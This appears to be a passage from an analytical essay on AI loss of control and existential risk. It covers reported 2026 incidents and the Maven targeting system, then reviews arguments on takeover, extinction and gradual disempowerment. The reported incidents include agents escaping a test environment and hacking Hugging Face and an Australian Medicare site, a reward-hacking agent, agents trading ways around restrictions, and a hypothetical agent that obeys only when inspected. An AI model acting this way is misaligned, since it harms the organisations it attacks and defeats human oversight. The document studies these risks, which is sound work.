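There have been other incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the day before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, it described another model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub. According to Veiga, Anthropic disclosed days later that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August.

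OpenAI's investigation of the July incident also found a smaller case. An agent assigned to recreate a software package exploited a flaw to reach the original and copied it into its submission. It questioned whether this was allowed, but went ahead and received a high reward. OpenAI says that most reward hacking consists of simple shortcuts, but that the examples it sees have become more complex as models have become more capable.

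These cases show that the July incident was not isolated, but we can't tell from them how often agents misbehave. AI companies run enormous numbers of agents, and outsiders see only the cases that the companies notice and publish.

### The International AI Safety Report's verdict

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities that could enable loss of control, but not at high enough levels to do so. They described the risk's likelihood, nature and timing as "unusually ambiguous". Experts disagreed about whether future systems would become capable enough, whether those systems would use their abilities against people, and whether monitoring would catch them.

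They set out three conditions for an active loss of control: AI systems must have the necessary abilities, they must tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. The abilities include deceiving people, evading oversight, carrying out long plans and continuing to operate despite attempts to shut them down. A system would have to combine several of these in the real world over a long period. By February, researchers had seen only simple versions of these abilities, mostly in laboratories, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

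The July incident weakens part of that reasoning. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. In July, agents kept an attack on real companies going for days by sharing what they had learned, and one that was running out of computing budget handed its work to a successor. But the main judgement probably still holds, because OpenAI regained control soon after it noticed, and nothing in the incident shows that the agents could have survived a determined effort to remove them.

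The incident also shows why the third condition matters. Agents with the same abilities and willingness to cheat could have done little harm without a route to other companies' computers. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider how important the systems around an AI are, what it can reach, and what it is allowed to do. People decide much of this when they deploy an AI, often under pressure to move quickly and spend less on safeguards.

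## How an AI could gain access to critical infrastructure

A system that only produces text can open a valve or move money only if someone acts on the text or software turns it into commands. The fourth premise of the argument for existential risk is that advanced AI will be able to affect critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would quickly endanger many people, in one of these ways. Otherwise, even a very capable system with dangerous aims could do little more than produce text.

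These systems depend on one another. Water pumps need electricity, and grid operators need working communications to match supply with demand, so a failure in one system can spread to others. But many of the computers at a power company or a hospital are not critical. Customers may lose power if a power company's control room fails, but they only get late invoices if its billing system does. To judge a report that an AI "got into" a health or energy system, we therefore need to know which computer it reached and whether it could change anything there.

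A bank could give an AI agent access to its payment system by authorising it to approve payments. The agent could also break in through a security flaw or, without any access of its own, persuade a clerk to send the money. Better security would close the flaw, but it wouldn't stop the bank from delegating too much or the clerk from believing a lie.

### The Maven targeting system

The US military has given AI a role in choosing what to bomb. Its Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software, combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), an analysis by an Air Force officer, Anthropic's Claude served as an extra reasoning layer within Maven. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first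 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said AI had helped shorten work from hours or days to seconds.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, which makes it harder to keep meaningful human control. Maven only recommends targets and people approve them, but if those people have no time to disagree, the recommendation in effect becomes the decision.

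The shortage of time was partly a choice. Having one analyst spend an hour on each of the 1,000 targets would take about 42 analysts working around the clock for a day, and planners could have checked many of the targets before the war began. According to The New York Times (2026), two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at US military commands.

### What is known about the Minab strike

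On the first day of the war, US missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. The New York Times found that the school had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite images showed a sports field painted on the asphalt. US intelligence records still listed the building as a military target.

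Most of what the public knows about AI's part in the Minab strike comes from anonymous officials. Bloomberg reported that some analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but that these were missing from the main targeting database (Chennamkulath, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, 2026). Its sources also said that Maven then recommended the site for attack and that some military staff trusted its recommendations too much (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the strike.

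CNN's sources describe a somewhat different failure. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that in their rush to provide targets, senior commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says these warnings were built into the military's own target-development software. So people may have trusted one output of their computers too much and ignored another, and haste would explain both.

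Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether Maven did more than pass on a wrong label, whether Claude played any part, or whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more likely. Bloomberg's later account gives AI a larger role, but both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

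The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to select a target in Belgrade, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such errors often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors when it simply copies existing military tasks. Minab is therefore weak evidence that AI causes such errors, and no evidence of an AI with unintended aims. It shows that an institution will give AI a part in life-and-death decisions without making sure someone checks the result.

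### Why organisations delegate

Cooper said in March that AI tools helped commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". If one side decides in seconds, an opponent that spends ten minutes on each decision may lose before it finishes. Some of the benefits don't come from taking less care. The Washington Institute cites a US general who says AI has cut the time needed to warn pilots of a threat from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

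Commercial competition works more slowly. Suppose a human check adds 3 percent to a payment company's costs and prevents one serious failure every 20 years. A rival that drops the check has lower costs every year and appears just as reliable in 19 years out of 20. The company that keeps the check may lose its customers before the rival has a failure that shows why the check was needed. Regulators can prevent this by requiring every company to keep the check, as they do with aircraft maintenance, but no regulator can impose one on rival armies.

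Organisations may also delegate even when it brings them little advantage. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and number of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November.

An accident doesn't necessarily reverse the military's growing use of AI. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that after the Minab school strike, Cooper's command tightened its targeting procedures and also used AI more to verify intelligence. *A Strike That Changed the Debate*, from the little-known outlet Developments Today, reports that the Pentagon required every branch of the armed forces to adopt Maven by September. Using AI more may be sensible if it compares old records with new satellite images, the check that people failed to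 make, but it also increases the military's dependence on AI.

### Why people may not take access back

Dependence matters because people can usually withdraw access they have granted. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) examines how they might fail to do so, using a method that engineers developed for dangerous machinery. The method treats an organisation as a loop in which a controller, here a person, sends commands to a process that contains an AI and receives information about the process. An analyst then asks how each part could fail. For example, the controller might give a necessary command too late or not at all.

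The paper applies this to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to search chat messages for bomb threats. In one version, the staff depend on the agent so heavily that they don't correct its mistakes. In another, the agent can predict which of its decisions the staff will inspect, and it follows instructions only in those cases. In a third, the agent has found better warning signs than those in its instructions, and the staff make the search worse by forcing it to obey, which suggests that human control doesn't always make a system safer.

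The paper also describes how safeguards weaken over time. After a few years without an accident, managers may conclude that a precaution is unnecessary, when they have only been lucky. Companies may refuse to switch a system off because doing so would lose them money or stop a service people need. As a small example, Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* that the US government defended one of Elon Musk's data centres in court by saying it had used Musk's AI to enable strikes on Iran.

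These failures are possible, but an invented case can't show how common they are. The analysis also covers only a person supervising a single AI system in operation. It leaves out groups of cooperating agents and self-improving systems, which worry supporters of the existential risk argument most.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an AI agent gained access to data without permission. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the Australian government released to parliament. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved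 both public and non-public data.

OpenAI told the agency in charge that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or login details, deleted anything, or set up a way to get back in. The website publishes statistics and does not run hospitals, so the breach did not put an essential service at risk, and it isn't evidence that the agent could have reached one. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised, so the full extent is unclear.

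The agent's behaviour is more worrying than the damage. It had an ordinary research question about medical spending, and it treated a government's security as an obstacle to answering it. The test behind the Hugging Face break-in involved hacking, so an agent might have confused the exercise with the real world. That explanation doesn't work here, because the question had nothing to do with hacking.

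People also took a long time to notice the breach. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. It took another month to notify the Australian agency, by emailing an address for tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the security flaw five days after OpenAI sent it. An agent that had tried to stay on the server would have had 12 weeks before the server's owners received any warning.

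### Influence through people

An AI without access of its own could still pay, persuade or deceive someone who has it. Uuk and colleagues found limited evidence that AI can change people's minds, and staff can refuse a strange request or report it. If one employee in 200 would agree to do something improper, an AI that approached 1,000 employees would almost certainly find at least one who agreed. But if one in 50 would report the approach, about 20 people would report it. This route is therefore risky for an AI that needs to stay hidden, unless it can tell in advance whom to ask.

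An AI's influence is harder to detect when it already has a legitimate job. An operator who reads an AI's summary of the night's alarms can act only on what the summary includes. According to Bloomberg's sources, some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, although nothing suggests that Maven was trying to persuade anyone. A system with unintended aims could exploit the same trust by leaving out information.

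### Whether a swarm could take over the internet

In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might take over the internet with a botnet, which would be taking access on a far larger scale. He described a "worry" about what the swarm "could be capable of" and did not predict that a takeover would happen. His warning assumes agents that are more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face but about as badly aligned. The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can yet say whether he was right.

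Amodei bases the claim on the Hugging Face attack and on the faster progress he had seen since the summer, but he gives no calculation. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, as METR has estimated, it will grow about threefold in six months and eightfold in twelve. Amodei does not show that this would be enough for agents to go from breaking into one company to controlling computers all over the world.

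Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, gives some further evidence for Amodei's view. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had left about 18,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki, where they traded answers and ways around their restrictions. Researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a library of ready-made code. The uploads are closer to Amodei's scenario than a break-in at a single company, because many programmers build RubyGems packages into their own software.

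Some critics dismissed the September warnings as hype. VandeHei and Allen complained that the warnings were vague and impossible to validate, which is fair in this case because Amodei does not say what would count as taking over the internet. Taken literally, the claim is hard to believe, because the internet consists of billions of devices with different owners and software, and a flaw in one product doesn't give access to the rest.

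A weaker version is much more plausible. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from late 2008, and some stayed infected for years, so building a very large, persistent botnet doesn't require superintelligence. But Amodei is talking about at least twenty times the damage caused by NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack often described as the most destructive ever. The White House estimated that NotPetya cost about $10 billion.

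Most computers in a botnet would be too weak to run a leading AI model, so the agents would still depend on data centres that someone could switch off. The botnet could keep running after such a shutdown. People would then have to clean up millions of machines, which would be enormously expensive but not an existential catastrophe.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a series of failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, though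 the failures might have looked like the start of an AI takeover of infrastructure to anyone who expects one.

Coincidence is a reasonable explanation for five large failures in a week only if such failures are common. If they happen independently and about once a week on average, the chance of five or more in any given week is under 0.4 percent, but the chance of at least one week like that in ten years is 85 percent. If they happen only once a fortnight on average, the ten-year chance is about 9 percent.

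AI did contribute indirectly, by finding security flaws quickly. Organisations have been rushing to fix them, which can itself break things, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. If one patch in a thousand causes an outage, an organisation that installs 200 patches a year will have an outage every five years on average. If AI finds ten times as many flaws, it will have two a year. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved.

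The outages show that AI can disrupt essential systems without having access to them. They do not support the premise that AI will gain control of infrastructure, since no AI gained access to anything as far as anyone knows. The outages also suggest that a real attack could be mistaken for ordinary failures for a while, because outsiders would see the same frozen screens either way.

### The balance of attack and defence

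Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers to find flaws, and they have some advantages. A software company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and one patch can protect every customer. If AI eventually finds nearly all serious flaws before software is released, infrastructure could end up safer than it was before AI.

Until then, an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. After a flaw is found, defenders still have to read the warning, confirm it, test a patch and install it without breaking anything. The Medicare case shows how slow the first two steps can be. AI agents could do more of this work, but only if organisations give them access to the systems being protected, which would add to the access that people grant AI.

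Much industrial equipment is old or cut off from the internet, which limits what an AI could do remotely. When hackers cut the power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand. But the Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges that were not connected to the internet. Old equipment can also be impossible to patch, and companies lose the option of manual control if they no longer employ anyone who knows how to use it.

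An AI also needs the infrastructure it might attack. If it shut down the power grid, its data centres would stop once their backup generators ran out of fuel. It would need factories in several countries to replace its chips. A system that planned ahead and needed to keep running would therefore have a strong reason to leave the power on. But some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack gave up their own chance of passing the test to help the group, so an AI might accept its own shutdown for the sake of some other aim. And a system that wanted control of the grid could take it without turning the power off.

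## From loss of control to extinction or permanent disempowerment

An AI that took over a power grid could do enormous damage, but people might still regain control and rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the chain of further steps needed for an existential catastrophe. The harm has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, it has to reach the whole of civilisation, and the survivors have to be unable to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents will attack a company without being told to, but it is little evidence of whether humanity could recover from something far larger.

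Sienicki and Sienicki also separate three outcomes: extinction, permanent disempowerment, and a collapse of civilisation that people survive but can never reverse. Extinction is probably the hardest to bring about, because people live almost everywhere and in very different conditions. Disempowerment may not require a disaster, so much of the existential risk would remain even if AI could not kill everyone.

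### Decisive strategic advantage

In the best-known version of the catastrophe, an AI system or group of systems suddenly gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses countries that might gain such a lead through AI, adds that the holder must be able to keep it indefinitely, since the losers might otherwise recover.

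*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains how supporters think a small lead could become decisive. AI would speed up AI research, so the leader would pull further ahead until nobody could close the gap. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of a few months could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. How much a lead matters depends heavily on the pace of progress. If two developers are 12 weeks apart and AI ability doubles every four months, the leader's AI is about 1.6 times as capable as its rival's, compared with 64 times if ability doubles every two weeks.

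So far, leads in AI have not lasted. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and, in 2024, nearly twelve times as much private investment. It still had no lasting lead in what its models could do, partly because more efficient methods let followers catch up with less hardware. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that rival states can steal a model or attack a data centre, and that military strength may depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones. The leader would also have to prevent or survive nuclear retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* concludes that it is "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage is possible.

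These arguments are about countries. A rogue AI would have no cities to threaten, so nuclear deterrence might not work on it. But it would also start without an army, factories or legal authority, and it would need data centres that people could destroy. The case for existential risk may not require an AI to dominate the world, however. If an AI permanently wrecked civilisation and destroyed itself in the process, people would be no better off than if it had taken over, even though it never held a decisive strategic advantage.

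### Why an indifferent AI might destroy people

An AI that could overcome all opposition would not necessarily kill anyone. The usual argument that it would do so relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different aims will have the same intermediate aims. People occupy land and use energy that the AI could use for something else. They might also switch it off, or build another AI with different aims.

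Competition for resources can be fatal without any hostility. The Yangtze river dolphin probably died out early this century, mainly because people used its river for fishing, shipping and hydroelectric dams. An AI that kept expanding its power stations and data centres could similarly take the farmland people need, and it would not need food or breathable air itself.

An AI that wanted to prevent interference would have a more direct reason to act against people, because they could build a rival AI. It could stop them by killing everyone, or by destroying the chip factories and watching for attempts to rebuild them, which would disempower people without causing their extinction. The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks extinction is more likely, because it is hard to see why an AI that didn't need human labour would keep people alive.

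An AI might spare people because it could do so while giving up very little. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build in space would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. Even a slight regard for people might then be enough to save them. But an AI with no regard for people would have no reason to give up even a little, and at first it could reach only Earth's resources.

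### RAND's extinction study

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could kill everyone. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, who worked with an engineer and a mathematician, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, and did not consider whether an AI would try to cause it.

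The team considered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive, because humanity is too spread out and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team still considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, though an AI would have to find a way to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone. Deliberately heating the planet by other means could in principle leave nowhere habitable, but it would take a huge industrial effort that international monitors would have to miss.

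The team therefore found extinction very hard to bring about but could not rule it out. An AI would have to meet four conditions:

- It adopts extinction as an objective.
- It gains control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It persuades people to help, and hides what it is doing for long enough.
- It can keep operating without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed.

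The last condition is a serious obstacle today because AI depends on people to maintain its power supply and make its chips, but that could change. In separate work on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that a software update could one day put millions of robots under the control of hostile AI.

The condition about objectives is more open to dispute. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the study found extinction implausible unless it was intended. That fits the three scenarios, which all involve turning a known danger against people, but the dolphin died out without anyone intending it. The study did not test what would happen if an AI already controlled most of the world's land and energy and used them for something else.

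*Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. This is a good reason not to treat RAND's result as an estimate of existential risk. The Dutch example is weaker evidence that such control would be permanent, because part of the government carried on from London and allies ended the occupation five years later. A conquered humanity would have no outside allies to free it, although an AI would have to hold every country at once.

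### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control slowly, without a takeover or any single AI that wanted power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because those systems depend on people. People influence them explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly because institutions need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over those roles, institutions lose a reason to serve people, and votes and purchases may then count for less too.

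Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. As AI replaces workers, more of the spending could come from companies and AI systems buying from one another. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of spending falls from 100 percent to 2 percent. People are then twice as rich but have little influence over what the economy produces, so their disempowerment is relative. It becomes absolute if they can no longer afford necessities, for example because machines outbid them for land and energy.

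Culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on, so ideas that badly harm the people who hold them tend to spread less well, though there have been many exceptions. If AI systems produced most culture and increasingly passed it to one another, ideas could spread without being good for people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a likely intermediate stage in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone. If the AI's leanings shape the results, important work could drift away from human values even while people still officially did it.

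Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and fight. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a general strike can bring down a government. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines as police would have less to fear from its citizens. Oil-rich countries are a partial precedent, because rulers with large oil incomes depend less on taxpayers.

People normally use one of these systems to correct another, as when voters regulate companies or newspapers expose officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this may not work if AI weakens people's influence over the economy, politics and culture at the same time. Wealth also buys political power and shapes culture, so people who lost influence over the economy would lose influence over the other two as well. At the extreme, institutions that no longer depended on people could use up what people need to survive, in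 which case the slow route would also end in extinction.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out politics. In the story, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But real societies notice what is happening and fight over it. They also react to what they expect, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing power to AI could therefore lead to strikes, bans or violent conflict long before the loss was complete.

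This argument gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth and uninterrupted, but less reason to expect people to win. Workers gained power in the past largely because employers and governments needed their labour. AI could remove that need, so people would have to resist while their labour was still needed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that each loss of control might be too subtle to notice until people had already given up their authority. There is also no agreed way to measure these losses yet. But some of them, especially mass unemployment, would be very easy to notice.

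Another objection is that gradual disempowerment might not be bad. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), compares it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people regret. A group can lose power without a disaster, as the aristocrats did, but they lost it to other people, with whom they shared basic needs and a legal system. If humanity lost power, it would depend on AI systems that might share neither. Barnett's argument also concerns whether the outcome would be good from an impartial point of view, and even a comfortable humanity would be disempowered if it could never again decide what happened to it.

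### Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100

Dung has tried to turn the case into a formal argument, in which the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. Extinction counts as one form of disempowerment. In slightly simplified form, the premises are:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to build it, they will.
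3. If they build it, some AI with that capability will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some of that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If such an AI tries, it will succeed by 2100.

To support premise 1, Dung argues that models have kept gaining abilities as they have grown, and that there is no known important ability that fails to improve with size. Dung also uses Ajeya Cotra's projection that the computing power available for the largest training runs will grow roughly ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100. Like Carlsmith's argument, Dung's requires AI to surpass people only in some fields that bring power.

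Premise 2 rests on money, military competition and the number of possible builders. As hardware gets cheaper and ideas spread, many countries, and eventually small groups, may be able to build what only a few companies can build today. Dung considers nuclear weapons a discouraging precedent, because more countries have acquired them despite international agreements, even though they are much easier to monitor than AI and have fewer profitable uses.

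Dung supports premise 3 by citing reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, and by noting that developers could not learn from an error that disempowered everyone. Every developer would also have to succeed at alignment, since a single misaligned system is enough to make the premise true.

Premise 4 relies on instrumental convergence. Taking power from people would remove interference and provide resources, so Dung expects an AI with almost any misaligned goal to try it once confident of success. Premise 5 is nearly a tautology, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried. Premise 1 therefore implicitly assumes that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

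Premise 4 is the weakest. Premise 3 is easy to accept because even a slight mismatch counts as misalignment, but a slight mismatch gives a system little reason to overthrow humanity. Dung concedes that an AI's motives might be as messy as a person's, with many tendencies that hold back the pursuit of power, but replies that only a small fraction of possible goals involve human wellbeing. This again treats training as if it picked goals at random. Another reply is that the reward function seems to fix a system's final goal, but the agent that researchers rewarded only for opening chests learned to hoard keys.

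Having many AI builders makes premise 4 more plausible, because only one system has to try. With enough builders over more than seventy years, one might well do so. But each additional builder also makes it harder for any one AI to be "capable" in Dung's sense, as premise 1 requires, because an AI that could overpower the world of 2026 might be unable to overpower a world full of equally capable systems.

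Dung also suggests reading the argument as a statement about probability, in which the conclusion is at least as likely as all the premises being true together. Someone who gave each of the first four premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put disempowerment by 2100 at 41 percent or more. Lowering premise 4 to 10 percent would reduce that minimum to about 5 percent.

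### Smaller disasters as warnings

Many people expect a weaker AI to attempt something terrible and fail before a stronger one could succeed, giving governments a reason to act. Dung accepts that this could happen but doubts that it would be enough, because the commercial and military incentives to develop AI would remain. Progress might also be too sudden for a useful warning, and an AI able to cause great damage might be clever enough to wait until it was sure of succeeding.

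An AI would find it hard to wait for a better chance to take control. Companies replace their models every few months, so an AI that waited might lose its chance to a successor with different aims. If it expected to be retired in six months, it might prefer a 10 percent chance of success now to no chance later. Every copy would also have to wait. If one run in a million acted early, a company that monitored billions of runs would see thousands of attempts.

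The Hugging Face break-in suggests that warnings are likely. An adequate response to them is much less certain, since OpenAI had failed to act on earlier signs of trouble. A larger disaster would be harder to overlook, but people might still blame it on one careless company.

### Rival AI systems

A single AI would have difficulty taking over a world with other AIs of similar ability. People could use some of them to detect and defeat a rogue system, and even misaligned systems might oppose it because they had different goals. Past leads in AI have not lasted, which makes such a world more likely, unless an intelligence explosion lets one developer get far ahead.

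However, AI systems that check one another do not necessarily protect people. The European powers of the 1880s were rivals that kept one another from dominating Europe, but they agreed on rules for dividing up Africa. AI systems might similarly bargain among themselves because fighting would leave them worse off, and people would be included only if they had something to offer or some of the systems were on their side.

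The AI systems may not be real rivals either. In the Hugging Face attack, agents cooperated even though OpenAI had meant them to work separately. They came from one company and had the same kind of task, so this is only weak evidence that systems from competing companies would join forces. But it does show that many agents don't necessarily provide many independent checks. The objection is strongest if developers train their systems differently and at least some of those systems are reliably aligned.

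### Trade instead of conflict

An AI might also gain more from trading with people than from fighting them, even if it were better at everything. Suppose a machine can produce 100 designs or make 50 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce one design or make two repairs. The machine gives up two designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a design. If the machine trades the person one design for each repair, both gain. Economists call this comparative advantage.

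The result assumes that the person exists. If the land and energy that support one person could run a second machine, that machine would make 50 repairs an hour instead of the person's two, and the first machine would gain more by replacing the person than by trading with them. Horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960.

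Fighting is destructive and risky, which makes trade more attractive. Suppose peaceful trade would give an AI 60 percent of what it wants, winning a war would give it 90 percent because war destroys things, and losing would give it nothing. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above two in three. People are therefore safest when they have plenty to offer and can still defend themselves. But an AI with an even chance of winning today might have a 95 percent chance in ten years, and it may then break a promise to keep trading.

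Legal rights could help protect people. AI systems that traded with one another would have reason to keep property secure, and taking everything from people might make other owners worry about their own property. This argument has weight, but a legal system can protect traders without protecting everyone. The Atlantic slave trade had contracts, insurance and courts, which protected the traders and not the enslaved people.

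### Getting control back

A loss of control is an existential catastrophe only if people can never reverse it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* identifies five things that an AI operating worldwide would depend on: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. People could contain the AI by denying it some of these, even without outsmarting it. They would then have to remove it before turning everything back on, because hidden copies might restart. Cutting off electricity could itself kill people, since hospitals and water pumps need it too.

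Preparation can therefore make an otherwise permanent loss of control recoverable. People could, for example, install physical switches that no software can override and store enough food and medicine to survive a long shutdown. Officials would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew the public could survive it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes loss of control as "increasingly plausible" and finds that the risks remain unaddressed.

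These measures are more useful against an AI that seizes control than against gradual disempowerment. For the gradual case, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* suggests automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices crash. A stock exchange can close for an hour because the economy can do without it for that long. If AI ran the hospitals, the farms and the tax office, and nobody remembered how to run them without it, stopping the system would mean losing those services unless people were first trained to replace it. That might take a generation, and it would need the support of people who were living comfortably under the existing system.

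## Why the speed of progress is taken as a danger in itself

Manual switches, stores of medicine and staff who can run a hospital without AI all take years to arrange, and people may not have years if AI improves quickly enough. Writers who treat speed as a danger in itself often fail to separate four arguments. They argue that fast progress leaves safety research behind, moves faster than laws and institutions can adapt, shortens the time between the first warning and the point of no return, and comes with a race in which cautious companies lose their lead. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

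### Safety research falls behind

Suppose a method for controlling AI takes 24 months to develop, while AI abilities double every four months. Abilities double six times before the method is ready, so it arrives for systems 64 times as capable as the ones its inventors had in mind. If they started with agents that could finish one-hour tasks, they now have to control agents that can finish 64-hour tasks. At seven months per doubling, the factor is about 11. In general, a method that takes *L* months to develop arrives for systems more capable by a factor of

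2^(*L*/*D*)

where *D* is the doubling time in months. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic cited a doubling time of about four months when it proposed that leading companies find a way to slow down or pause together.

The calculation matters only for safeguards that work less well on more capable systems, and not all do. A bank's limit on an agent's spending holds however capable the agent is, unless the agent finds a way around the bank. Monitoring a model's written reasoning has lost effectiveness much faster, partly because newer designs need such reasoning less, so a change in design can make a method outdated just as a rise in ability can.

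The calculation also assumes that safety research keeps its old pace while the rest of AI research speeds up. Only the ratio of *L* to *D* affects the result. If AI made both kinds of research twice as fast, the method would take 12 months, abilities would double every two months, and the factor would still be 64. If AI sped up only the work on abilities, the factor would be 4,096. Some imbalance is likely, because AI is best at work that a computer can check, and much safety research can't be checked that way. But AI does help with safety research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a commenter called Nick, who used to think slowing down was pointless and changed his mind after seeing how much agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew. On that view, six extra months are worth far more now than they were a few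 years ago.

### Laws and institutions fall behind

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. The European Union's AI Act is a fair example of this slowness. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. ChatGPT came out about halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original draft hardly covered. At a four-month doubling time, 40 months allows ten doublings, or growth by a factor of about a thousand.

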